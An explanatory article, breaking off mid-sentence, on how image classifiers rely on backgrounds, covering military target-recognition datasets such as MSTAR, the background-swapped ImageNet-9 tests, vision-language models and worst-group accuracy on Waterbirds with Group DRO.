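# Background Reliance in Image Classifiers and Its Implications for Military Target Recognition

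## Shortcuts, backgrounds and the images used for target recognition

Background reliance is an image classifier's use of pixels outside an object to decide what the object is. A classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "bird" in a civilian system, or "T-72 tank" or "ZIL-131 truck" in a military one. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is military software that assigns a class to an object in sensor data, and much of the public research on it concerns vehicles. A program that identifies a vehicle partly from the field around it can score very well on images taken in that field, but may misidentify the vehicle elsewhere.

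### How training picks up the background

Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set aside some of a collection of labelled images as a test set and train the network on the rest. They score each of the network's answers with a loss, a number that is higher when the network gives less probability to the correct label, and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the average loss across all the training images. This is called standard training, or empirical risk minimisation. The engineers then freeze the weights and measure how often the network labels the test images correctly.

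This procedure does not specify which part of an image is the object. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) points out that a network can improve its score by using any correlation between images and labels that holds in both the training and test sets.

A small example shows how far this can go. Take 1,000 training images, half of tanks and half of trucks, and suppose that the network can extract only two cues from each. One is the shape of the vehicle, which points to the correct class 90% of the time (some vehicles face the camera, some stand behind a bush). The other is the background, which points to the correct class 95% of the time, because the photographer found most of the tanks on a firing range and most of the trucks on a road. If the two cues go wrong independently of each other, the images divide like this:

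| Shape cue | Background cue | Images |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 855 |
| right | wrong | 45 |
| wrong | right | 95 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 |

A network that uses only the vehicle's shape makes 100 mistakes, while one that uses only the background makes 50. Combining the two cues does not reduce the errors further. When the cues agree, either one gives the same answer. They disagree on 140 images, where the background is right 95 times and the shape 45 times. The rule with the fewest errors therefore always follows the background and ignores the vehicle's shape.

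Real networks minimise a smooth loss rather than a count of errors, which weakens this result but does not overturn it. Under the usual loss (cross-entropy), the best weight for each cue in this example is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, for the background and ln(0.90/0.10), about 2.20, for the shape. The network therefore gives shape some weight, but the background's weight is larger by about 0.75, so whenever the cues conflict the network chooses the background's answer with 68% confidence.

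If the network is then used where tanks and trucks share one road, it labels every vehicle a truck, because it associates that background with trucks. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance, while the shape-only network would still score 90%. Engineers would miss this problem if they drew their test images from the same shoot as their training images. On those images the background network scores 95% and the shape-only network 90%, so they would choose the background network.

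Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, reach a similar place from another direction. In their toy model of a two-class classifier, the best weight on a feature is proportional to a difference of averages:

w ∝ E[φ(x₁)] − E[φ(x₂)]

Here φ measures how strongly the feature is present in an image, and the two terms are its average over images of one class and its average over images of the other. Mital and colleagues had parts of vehicles in mind. But the formula has no term for where in the image a feature sits, so a patch of gravel counts on the same terms as a gun barrel. It also shows when a background is harmless. A background that looks the same behind both classes gets a weight of zero, and so does one that varies but varies equally for both. Trouble starts when the background differs from class to class.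 (Mital and colleagues only suggest that the idea extends to deep networks; a toy model cannot prove that it does.)

### A cue in the data and a cue in the model

The firing range in the example is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. The link between the firing range and the tank label is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a label and a feature that does not define it, because a tank need not be on a firing range. The move to the shared road is a distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

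A cue can exist in a dataset without a particular model using it. Xiao and colleagues tested for each separately on ImageNet-9, a set of everyday photographs with altered backgrounds. They trained networks on photographs with the object removed and checked whether the accuracy beat guessing, which would show that backgrounds carry some signal. They also changed the backgrounds shown to networks trained on whole photographs, to find out whether ordinary networks use that signal.

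The distinction matters because the questions can have different answers. A dataset may be full of background cues that a particular network does not use, as with the shape-only network above. And a network's accuracy on images with the vehicle removed does not directly measure what another network does with the whole image, because the second network can also use the vehicle.

Relying on background can be reasonable. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that human vision also uses the surrounding scene to recognise objects, and a person who expects ships to be on water will rarely be wrong. Background helps as long as the link between object and scene holds. That link is unreliable in military use, because the opponent chooses where to put its vehicles.

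### Visible light, heat and radar

What counts as background depends on the sensor. An ordinary camera records reflected light, so the background is the terrain, sky, roads and vegetation, along with the weather and time of day, which change the brightness and shadows across the whole image.

A thermal infrared camera records the heat objects give off. A running engine shows up brightly, but so may a rock or a strip of tarmac after a day in the sun. The contrast between vehicle and ground also changes as both cool. Mital and colleagues used only night-time images because the sun's effect on different materials made daytime scenes too complicated for them to simulate.

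Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path, with bright pixels marking strong echoes. The Cranfield University paper *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* attributes the interest in SAR to its ability to work at night and in any weather, which cameras in the visible band cannot do. The radar counterpart of a photograph's background is clutter, the echoes from the ground and vegetation around the target. Clutter can look like featureless grain to a person, so someone glancing at the images would not recognize a firing range in them, and a shortcut based on the background would be hard to spot. Object and background are also harder to separate in radar images, because a vehicle blocks the beam and leaves a dark shadow on the ground behind it. The shadow lies outside the vehicle, but its outline depends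 on the vehicle's shape.

### Three public sets of vehicle images

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is the radar dataset most researchers in the field know. It dates from 1995, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory still lists it on its public data site, the Sensor Data Management System. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, count 14,557 images of ten types of military vehicle, at a resolution of 0.3 metres, with each vehicle centred and surrounded by grass. The ten include the T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The collection covered three grassy sites, but most of the public images come from one.

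The standard MSTAR test uses a smaller portion of the data. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports that networks train on 3,671 chips (small images, each cut out around one object) taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees below the horizontal, and engineers test them on 3,203 chips taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks score about 99%. Two degrees is a small change, and the same ground can appear in both the training and test chips, so this test is close to the one in the example above, which could not tell the background network from a good one.

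Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. The dataset contains 40 types of civilian vehicle (cars, buses, vans, trucks and a few special vehicles) in five scenes: sandstone, bare soil, a factory, an urban area and woodland. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya found that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and worked with 97,375 chips, still several times the size of MSTAR.

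Adding scenes does not by itself remove the spurious correlations. In the version of ATRNet-STAR that trains on two scenes and tests on the other three, the sandstone images cover all 40 vehicle types but the bare-soil images cover only 11. A network that recognises bare soil can therefore rule out 29 types without using the vehicle itself. Shaya reports a median vehicle box of 45 by 45 pixels in a chip of 128 by 128, so the surroundings fill about seven-eighths of a typical chip.

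The third set, from the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), is video. The US Army's former night-vision directorate filmed eight classes of vehicle, from a pickup truck to the T-72, in mid-wave infrared and visible light, by day and by night, at distances of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 metres. The vehicles drove in rough circles so that the camera caught them from every side. The number of frames overstates the variety in the set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Mital and colleagues warn that splitting frames at random between training and test gives unrealistically high scores, so they split them by the direction the vehicle faced. This deals with the near-duplicates, but it does not put the vehicles on different ground in training and test.

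These sets are few largely because of cost. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* notes that collecting radar images requires a radar on an aircraft, which costs far more than taking photographs, and that a network trained on too little varied data will fit the quirks of that data. Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of the studies of radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

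Small image sets can mislead people too. Soldiers often learn to recognise vehicles through thermal sights by studying pictures, and psychologists who study this training have borrowed a concept called overshadowing. It predicts that trainees will notice a target's most striking feature, learn little about the others, and so struggle when dust or distance hides that feature. In a small set, the striking feature may not be part of the vehicle. If a warm patch of ground appears in only one picture, a trainee can identify the picture by memorising the patch, and will pass any exam that reuses the picture. This weakness comes from the pictures and the exam, so it can affect both people and classifiers.

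Good training can counter this. O'Kane and O'Connor (1998), in *Strategy for combat vehicle thermal recognition training*, ran an experiment with 109 soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, and concluded that their software taught features of the vehicle itself, namely the shapes and positions of its heat sources, mainly the engine. Testing soldiers on vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings is still the way to tell whether they have learned these features or just the training pictures.

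### The network that learned the weather

Writing on this subject often repeats a story about tanks. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It works perfectly, even on photographs that the researchers had held back, but fails completely on new ones. Someone then notices that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

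There is no good evidence that the tank story happened. The writer Gwern Branwen collected dozens of tellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no primary source for any of them. The tellings differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs and what the network detected (clouds, shadows, the time of day, a difference in how the film was developed). Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduced it as a "legend" in an early printed version from 1992, but Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year repeats it without the word. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, lists the story as *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, but the report attached to the entry is Branwen's essay calling it a legend.

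The most likely source of the tank story is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email that appears in the online discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles, about fifty years earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin stood up in the audience and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He does not mention anyone checking this.

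Branwen guesses that the talk at Fredkin's meeting concerned work at the Philco company. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) later described that work, a two-level statistical procedure for detecting complex targets in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A related Philco report describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so if this was the system, it probably could not have made the mistake in the story. The tank story is best treated as unverified, and as false in its usual form.

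Branwen goes further and argues that a modern network would be unlikely to fail in this way. Engineers now routinely even out the brightness of images and vary them at random during training, and they usually start from a network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. He grants that datasets have biases, and cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a car recogniser's score fell from 57% to 36% when they moved it from one photograph collection to another. But he notes that the score did not fall to zero.

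Branwen is probably right about overall brightness. His reassurance is weaker for backgrounds in general, because it depends on large and varied collections, and MSTAR images come mostly from one field. Shaya used much the same workflow that Branwen describes, with a network pretrained on photographs, evened-out contrast, and random flips and shifts. The network still identified MSTAR vehicles far more often than chance after he had blanked them out. This result shows that the data contain a background cue that survives the usual precautions, but it does not yet show how much a network relies on that cue when the vehicle is visible.

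## Background-swapped ImageNet tests

To measure how much a network relies on the background when the object is visible, researchers keep the object and change the background. Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9, the best-known dataset for this purpose, and researchers in 2026 still use it or adapt its design.

### How the images are made

ImageNet contains more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, many of them narrow (over a hundred are dog breeds). Xiao and colleagues merged part of it into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, musical instrument, primate and fish. They kept only photographs with exactly one bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the object is. They used broad classes because too few photographs had boxes to support the narrow ones. The resulting dataset has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class, or 45,405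 and 4,050 in total.

A rectangle around a bird also contains some sky, so the researchers cut objects out along their outlines using GrabCut, an algorithm that starts from the rectangle and separates the object from its surroundings by colour and edges. They then checked the test images by hand and removed bad cut-outs, such as those that kept a lot of background. They did not do this for the training images.

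From this material they made seven altered versions of the set:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered with repeated background | unchanged |
| No-FG | blacked out along its outline | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from an image of the same class |
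| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from an image of the next class in the list |

For Only-BG-T, the researchers covered the object by repeating the largest strip of the photograph outside the object's bounding box. A neural network could have filled the area more convincingly, but it might also have learned to associate insects with flowers and filled a gap in a flower with an insect. The backgrounds in the three Mixed versions come from these tiled images.

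### The background gap

The main measure is the background gap, or BG-gap:

BG-gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Both versions contain the same cut-out objects. The only systematic difference is whether the background fits the object's class, so a network that ignored backgrounds would have a gap of about zero.

Xiao and colleagues report results for two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. One copy learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the other learned only the nine broad classes, from a training set with about four times as many photographs as ImageNet-9.

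| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| **BG-gap** | **6.0 points** | **14.3 points** |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The two copies have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but one loses more than twice as much accuracy as the other when the background no longer matches the object. Across the five architectures of each kind tested, the gap ranged from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and from 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes.

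The 14.3-point gap slightly understates the effect of a wrong background. If Mixed-Rand draws evenly from all nine classes, one image in nine still gets a background from its own class, and the gap would be about 16 points if every background came from a different class. The understatement is larger when there are fewer classes. In a test with only tanks and trucks, half of the random backgrounds would match, and the gap would be only half of the full effect.

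### Why own-class pasting is the baseline

Cutting and pasting an object leaves rough edges and can carry over traces of the old background. Both can lower accuracy whatever the new background is, so comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs, though simpler, would not isolate the effect of changing the background.

Comparing only Original with Mixed-Rand would be misleading for ResNet-50, because the version trained on all of ImageNet and the version trained on nine classes would look equally dependent on backgrounds. The first loses 19.9 points and the second 20.7. But most of the first version's loss, 13.9 points, occurs between Original and Mixed-Same, where the class of the background has not changed. The second version loses only 6.4 points in that step.

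Pasting causes only part of the accuracy drop between the original images and Mixed-Same. Mixed-Same matches backgrounds only by broad class, so a seabird may appear in front of woodland from another bird's photograph. A network that relies on the link between seabirds and the sea will lose accuracy on such images, and the BG-gap does not include that loss.

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) uses a stricter check. Li cuts out each object and pastes it back onto its own photograph, so the scene stays the same and only the pasting can change a network's answer. Li excludes any network whose number of correct answers on 800 such images changes by more than eight. On one set of photographs 18 of 20 networks passed, and on another only 14 did. Pasting alone therefore disturbs a fair share of ordinary networks, and a test without such a control cannot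 separate that disturbance from background reliance.

### What a blanked object gives away

Removing the object is harder than it sounds, because the hole carries information too. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black, so that it had little chance to learn about backgrounds, and tested it on images that contained only backgrounds. It scored about 23%, where guessing among nine classes gives 11%. Their explanation is that the size of the blanked rectangle hints at the size of the object, and size differs by class. (Slivers of background in the uncleaned training cut-outs may account for part of the score as well.)

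Blacking out an object along its outline leaves its silhouette visible, which is a strong clue to what the object is. A network trained and tested on such images reached 70.9% accuracy, against 54.3% with black rectangles over the objects and 50.3% with tiled backgrounds. The outline version also keeps the bits of background in the corners of the box, which may help a little. Someone who blanks out a tank along its edges and reports high accuracy on "the background" may have measured how well the network recognizes the tank's shape.

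### Information that is available and information that is used

The ImageNet-9 experiments measure separately how much class information backgrounds contain and how much a model relies on it. Xiao and colleagues trained new networks on the three background-only versions of the dataset. These networks scored around 40 to 50% on unaltered photographs, against 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds clearly contain information about the class.

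The retrained networks showed that backgrounds contain information about an object's class, but a network that has not been retrained may use much less of it. The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored only 17.8% on images that contained nothing but tiled backgrounds, while the copy trained on the nine classes scored 43.6% on the same images.

Retraining can overstate the role of the background when the new network learns from the holes, as above. A low score, however, does not prove that the background is uninformative, because the new network may have had too few images to find the pattern. This is more likely with a few thousand radar chips than with 45,000 photographs.

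Testing a fixed network on altered images has a different weakness. The images are unlike anything in its training, so its errors may come from their unfamiliarity rather than from reliance on the background. A low background-only score also doesn't show that a network ignores backgrounds. One network scored 17.8%, not far above guessing, but its BG-gap of 6 points shows that the background still changes some of its decisions when the object is present.

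The size of a network's reaction to an altered image is therefore a poor guide to what the reaction means. *DECAF* (You, 2026) examined this with 72 networks and ImageNet-9 images. It took pairs of images with the same object on two backgrounds, revealed each pair gradually from an uninformative image, and recorded the difference between the network's scores for the two images at each stage. A difference in the same direction as the final one counts as evidence, and one in the opposite direction counts as contradiction. If the complete images produce almost the same score, any earlier difference counts as fragility.

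Next, You compared cases with nearly identical total reactions but different behaviour, which You had measured separately. The largest of the three components matched the behaviour in 96.4% of cases. The total alone matched it in 35.0%, about the rate expected from guessing among three options. Changing only how the images were revealed raised the total reaction by nearly 80% but barely changed the evidence component. The BG-gap avoids some of these problems because it counts right and wrong answers on complete images and compares one kind of pasted image with another.

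### Bad backgrounds, chosen on purpose

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one that made the network predict the background's class.

The 87.5% figure needs careful interpretation because a long search can find rare failures. If the search covers 3,600 test backgrounds from the eight other classes, and each has an independent 1-in-1,700 chance of causing the error, it would still succeed for about 88% of objects. The figure therefore applies to an opponent who can try thousands of backgrounds against the network before choosing one. It is more worrying that some single backgrounds worked on many objects. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

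Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves to separate the search for a hard pairing of objects and backgrounds from the measurement of its effect. The images combined eight kinds of object (animals and vehicles) with eight kinds of background, all taken from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled outlines. Li used one half of the classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible ways to pair the objects with the backgrounds, then tested the other half on that pairing with new photographs. Among the 14 networks that passed the pasting check, average accuracy was 43.7%, against 50.3% for random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds.

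The fall was slightly larger, 7.4 points, on the photographs used in the search, but Li does not treat this as proof, because a pairing chosen as the hardest of many will look harder than it is on the images used to choose it. Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, account for most of the fall. Without those four labels, the remaining fall is too uncertain to count as evidence. There is good evidence that some bad backgrounds are bad for many networks, but much weaker evidence that this holds for objects and backgrounds in general.

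In Li's figures for individual combinations of object and background, accuracy for both cars and trucks was 19 points lower on grass than on flat grey. Accuracy for trucks fell by less than one point against the sky, and grass did not affect accuracy for dogs. These are civilian vehicles in ordinary photographs, so the numbers do not transfer to a radar image of a T-72. But they show that a background's effect depends on the object, and that an average over all combinations can hide a large loss in one of them.

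### Images that need their background

Xiao and colleagues also compared a network's answers on three versions of each photograph: the original, the object on a random background, and the background alone. For about 35% of images, the network needed the original background, meaning it was right on the original photograph but wrong when the object was on a random background. For only about 3%, the background led the network to misclassify an object it would have classified correctly without it.

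"Need" is a little strong, because the test has no Mixed-Same step and its count therefore includes images that the network gets wrong because of the pasting. For this network, which was trained on ImageNet-9 itself, accuracy falls from 86.0% on originals to 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. Some of the 35% must come from the drop between originals and Mixed-Same.

### More data and random backgrounds

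Xiao and colleagues trained networks on sets ranging from a quarter of the size of ImageNet-9 to four times its size. As the training set grew, accuracy rose on every test, but the BG-gap stayed almost the same. This makes sense if the added photographs link objects to scenes in the same way as the originals, because the background would still help predict the object.

Other figures in the same paper are less consistent with this. The gap is 20.2 points for the network trained on ImageNet-9 and 14.3 for the one trained on the enlarged set, so the extra photographs may have removed up to six points, but most of the gap remained. The smallest set in the experiment had about 11,000 images, several times as many as the standard MSTAR training set, so the result may not hold for a set that small.

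Xiao and colleagues divided the nine classes into 144 narrower ones, on the theory that a network must study the object to tell similar animals apart. This reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Training on all of ImageNet reduced it much more, but they could not explain why.

In the other experiment, they trained a network on Mixed-Rand, where the background carries no information about the class. This nearly closed the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, on which the network scored 71.3% and 71.5%. It also scored 22 points higher than the ordinary network on Mixed-Next, where every object has a background from the wrong class. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%.

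Most of the 13-point drop seems to come from the rough cut-outs and tiled scenes rather than from the loss of background information. In the paper's full table of results, a network trained on Mixed-Same, whose backgrounds do fit the class, scored only 75.0% on ordinary photographs, a drop of 11 points. Better cut-outs might let networks train on random backgrounds with a much smaller loss of accuracy. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) automates the swapping with trained networks that find the object and fill the hole it leaves.

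### Classifiers in 2026

In 2020, more accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps. Among those trained on all of ImageNet, the least accurate had a gap of 13.6 points, and the three most accurate had gaps between 6 and 9. If that trend has continued, the problem may have faded since.

It has not. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks like ResNet-50, vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and exchange information between all of them) and CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They put objects on backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. To measure how related two classes are, they used the list of weights that a classifier keeps for each class in its last layer. Classes that a network treats as similar have weights that point in similar directions, so the distance between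 classes i and j is one minus the cosine of the angle between their weights u:

D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

They averaged this distance over ten networks. A hen on a background from a photograph of another bird is a near pairing, while a hen on a background from a photograph of a television is a far one.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models, by 9 to 19 percentage points from the nearest pairings to the farthest. CLIP showed the same pattern, so training on language had not removed the effect. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain backgrounds (black, white or noise) than for the original photographs. Given only the background, six representative models chose the correct class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

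Some of these figures depend on design choices. Bersch and colleagues filled the holes in their backgrounds with a neural network, under human supervision, a method Xiao and colleagues avoided for fear of leaving hints. Part of the 13.3% could come from such hints. The steady decline also depends on measuring distance through classifiers, because the curve had a different shape when Bersch and colleagues used a dictionary of word meanings instead. They ruled out several simpler explanations, including the size and position of the pasted object and visible seams around it.

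They also looked for the cause inside one vision transformer. In most of the extra errors at large distances, few patches pointed to the object's class. In a smaller number, many patches pointed to the right class but the final answer did not match them. Giving those patches more weight raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but they measured this on the same images they had used to develop the procedure, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

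### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. It does not choose from a fixed list of classes, so researchers usually ask it whether a certain object is in the image.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used real photographs instead of pasting objects onto new backgrounds. For each object, GPT-4 listed things that often appear with it (cues), such as a street for a fire hydrant. An automatic detector then sorted the photographs by whether those cues were present. On COCO photographs, Qwen3.5, an open model from 2026, recognised objects 96.9% of the time when the cue was present and 86.4% when it was not. GPT-4o-mini, an older commercial model, fell from 88.0% to 67.6%. The cue also produced false sightings, with Qwen3.5 reporting an absent object in 6.8% of photographs that contained the cue and 0.3% of those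 that did not.

Real photographs have no seams, but they can differ in more than the background, since a fire hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or half hidden. For each object, Hosseini and colleagues report the companion with the largest effect out of as many as 32 candidates, which raises the averages just as searching for the worst background does. They compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that the effects were real.

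Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, went back to editing images, with a control that plays the part of Mixed-Same. They erased an object from a photograph, left its usual companions in place, and asked 40 open models whether the object was there. They then asked the same models about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph. Reliance on the scene is the difference between the two error rates:

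reliance = error on the erased object − error on the unrelated object

Any damage from the editing affects both questions, so subtracting removes much of it.

Ordinary rankings appear to be a poor way to choose a model for misleading scenes. Across 18 models, rankings on questions about random objects had almost no relation to rankings on questions about objects that the scene suggested (a correlation of −0.15). Choosing models by adding measured reliance to ordinary error cut the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on new images from two photograph collections. The method did not help on COCO, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

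Models also differ in whether the background helps or hurts. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that LLaVA named objects correctly 62% of the time in full scenes and 71% with the scene removed, while another model, InternVL, did better with the scene. According to *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), removing the background helps when the object is clear, but when the object is partly hidden, models can use its surroundings as clues. A vehicle under a camouflage net is closer to the hidden case, where a model has the most reason to rely on the terrain and is most vulnerable to misleading terrain.

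A background can shift a model's score without changing its answer. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) measured this in CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, using images of birds pasted on land or water. Switching between land and water moved the score margin between the two classes 1.39 to 1.67 times as far as switching between two backgrounds of the same type. The type of background therefore matters, but changing the scenery within one type also moves the margin considerably. Without the same-type comparison, the whole shift would appear to come from the switch between land and water.

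Telling a model to ignore the background does not solve the problem. When Hosseini and colleagues told three models to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds, false sightings in the presence of the companion rose in all three, nearly doubling in LLaVA from 12.5% to 24.6%. They also trained simple classifiers on the output of a model's image-processing part alone and found a gap about as large as in the full model, so the reliance seems to begin before any words are involved. Neither Hosseini and colleagues nor Mohammad and Younis tested the largest commercial models of 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is an open question.

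### Cues that stay after removal

Removing an object or a background from a picture does not always remove its influence. Hosseini and colleagues deleted the image patches that covered an object before the model processed them, then asked the model whether the object was there. When the photographs contained a strong companion, meaning something that often appears with the deleted object, Qwen2-VL still answered yes 50.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% for a completely black image. It answered yes 37.2% of the time when the companion was absent, so the companion explains only part of the effect. The researchers suspect that such unusual images confuse the models. The missing patches also trace the object's outline, which may act as a clue like the silhouettes in ImageNet-9.

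A different kind of persistence occurs inside the network, after it has processed the whole image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier twice, once on an original image and once on a copy without a certain cue, such as the background. At one layer of the network, they replaced the internal values at the cue's location with the values from the cue-free run, and let the network finish. They then calculated how much of the cue's effect this had undone:

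W = (z_original − z_replaced) / (z_original − z_removed)

Here z is the network's score for its original answer in the normal run, the run with replaced values, and the run on the cue-free image. A W of 1 means the replacement had as much effect as removing the cue from the image, and a W of 0 means it had no effect.

W was high in early layers but collapsed later, typically about 57 to 66% of the way through the network, because the cue's effect had spread to other locations. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found similar spreading from the object to the background. In vision transformers, the network's values in background areas indicated the object's class about 90% of the time, and covering the object reduced this sharply.

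These results limit what anyone can conclude from a heat map, which marks the areas a network responds to most. If the map comes from a late layer, a bright spot over a vehicle may contain evidence from the field around it. A test of background reliance should therefore change the pixels before they enter the network. Even this change can lower accuracy. When Wang and Lu removed backgrounds from the input of networks trained on birds against land and water, accuracy on the birds whose background had matched their class fell from 98.1% to 93.0%.

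## Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The BG-gap is a difference between two averages, so it can miss a large drop in accuracy for one combination of object and scene, such as Li's trucks on grass. Researchers find such drops by scoring each combination separately and reporting the lowest score. They usually test on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which a few birds appear on the wrong background.

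### Birds on land and water

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by combining birds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset with scenes from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. They cut out each bird along the outline provided in the Caltech-UCSD dataset and pasted it onto either water (an ocean or a natural lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

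A group is the set of images that share both a class and a background type. The 4,795 training images form four groups of very different sizes:

| | Land | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

(Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the same four numbers but attach them to the wrong groups. Sagawa and colleagues' own count of 56 waterbirds on land settles the order.)

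*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,199 validation images, which researchers use to choose training settings, and 5,794 test images. Unlike in the training set, half of each class in both sets is on land and half on water, because with the training proportions the rare groups would be too small to score reliably. Sagawa and colleagues could arrange this because they made the images by pasting birds onto backgrounds. They note that they could not do the same for their other datasets, and someone who has to photograph real vehicles could not do it either.

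### How an average hides a failing group

A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts its type from the background would be right on 95.0% of images with the same group proportions as the training set (3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795), but wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land.

A failure confined to one small group is even harder to notice. Only 56 of the training images (1.2%) show waterbirds on land, so a classifier that gets all of them wrong and every other image right has 98.8% training accuracy.

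Real networks come close to this. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way, and after one pass through the images its accuracy was 93.8% on average but 6.7% on its worst group. After 300 passes, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

The second figure in each pair is the worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

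worst-group accuracy = min over g of (accuracy on group g)

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for any new mix of the four groups, because accuracy on a mix is a weighted average of the four group accuracies. An evaluator can therefore rely on it without knowing how often waterbirds will appear on land. The bound holds only if each group still contains the same kind of images. The land backgrounds in Waterbirds are two kinds of forest, so the bound does not cover a gull in a car park.

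Worst-group accuracy can be low because of the background, but also because a group's objects are small or blurred. To separate these causes, Kirichenko and colleagues tested a network on birds against plain grey backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the ordinary test images to 93.7% on the grey ones, so the background caused most of the errors.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

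Standard training minimises the average loss, in which waterbirds on land count for 1.2%. Sagawa and colleagues minimised the loss of the worst group instead, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO):

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, and L_g is the average loss on the training images of group g. The obvious procedure is to find the worst group at each step and train on that group alone, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier method of this kind unstable. They gave each group an importance q_g, with the four importances adding up to 1, and changed these gradually:

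1. Take a small batch of training images and calculate the loss on the groups in it.
2. Multiply each group's importance by exp(η × L_g), where η is a small step size, then divide all four by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, with each group's loss counting in proportion to its importance.

For example, suppose all four groups start with an importance of 25%, the step size is 0.01, and the loss stays at 1.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.5 for the other groups. After 100 updates, waterbirds on land have an importance of 48% and the other groups 17.5% each. The 56 images of waterbirds on land then have about 40 times the influence they have under standard training. As the network learns to classify them, their loss falls, and importance shifts to whichever group then has the highest loss.

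This fails if the network can memorise its training images, which a network as large as ResNet-50 easily does. Its training loss is then close to zero on every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the objective has almost nothing left to improve. The network still does badly on new waterbirds on land because it has memorised 56 pictures without learning enough about the birds. Strong regularisation, meaning any restriction that keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, prevents this. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds:

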